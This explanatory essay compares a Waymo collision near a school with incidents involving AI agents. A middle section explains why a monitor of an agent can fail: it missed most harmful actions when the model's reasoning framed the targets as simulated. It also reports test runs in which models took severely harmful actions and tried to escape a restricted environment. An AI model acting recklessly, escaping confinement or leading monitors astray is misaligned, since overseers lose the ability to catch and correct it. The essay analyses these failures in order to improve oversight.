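Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably breaking the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. It may have been, but the published facts don't prove it. The car had just turned left from a stop sign, so it was probably speeding up, and gentle acceleration would have taken it from 15 mph at the edge of the zone to 17 mph in under 30 feet. Waymo's speed log could settle whether it broke the limit inside the zone.

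In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. This is a good reason to prefer Waymo's car to a typical driver, but the standard in negligence law is a reasonably careful driver. California drivers must go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even if that means driving below the posted limit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly uses "careful and competent" human drivers as its standard. A reference driver that chose its own speed on the approach to a school would be a fairer test of careful driving than one that only reacts. Researchers could build one from recordings of good drivers passing schools at drop-off time,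 though people would disagree about which drivers count as good.

### What one explained failure can change

Suppose that, according to the safety case for an AI agent, the agent acts recklessly in 1 session in 10,000 and a monitor misses 1 reckless session in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected reckless session in a million. The multiplication assumes that whatever makes the agent reckless doesn't also make the monitor more likely to miss the recklessness.

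Anthropic's investigation found a case where that assumption failed. The company ran the incident transcripts through part of the monitoring system described in its August risk report. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

If this happened every time, the agent in the example would have an undetected reckless session once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the safety case claimed. One more incident would barely change anyone's estimate of how often the agent acts recklessly, but it would invalidate the argument that the monitor makes such sessions a hundred times less dangerous. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't fully solve the problem. In the internal research model's case, the monitor raised an alarm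 only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. One monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't would together have caught both cases.

The incidents also revealed that none of Anthropic's tests before release had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic built such a test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These results show that a low failure rate in the older tests depended on leaving out this kind of situation. They don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right that it was a simulation.

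Developers can learn too narrow a lesson from an incident. If Anthropic had trained its models only to avoid publishing malicious software in hacking exercises, they would have passed a repeat of the Mythos 5 test but might still have behaved recklessly elsewhere. The company tested related situations in ordinary software work and found that Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in about 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. It expects its tests still have other gaps.

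The Santa Monica collision could have a similar effect on the case for Waymo's cars. One minor injury barely changes a crash rate based on more than 270 million miles. But about 3,067 cars were running the same generation of software. If NHTSA finds that this software treats a street just outside a school zone like any other street, even when children are getting out of cars, the finding will apply to every Waymo car that was running it.
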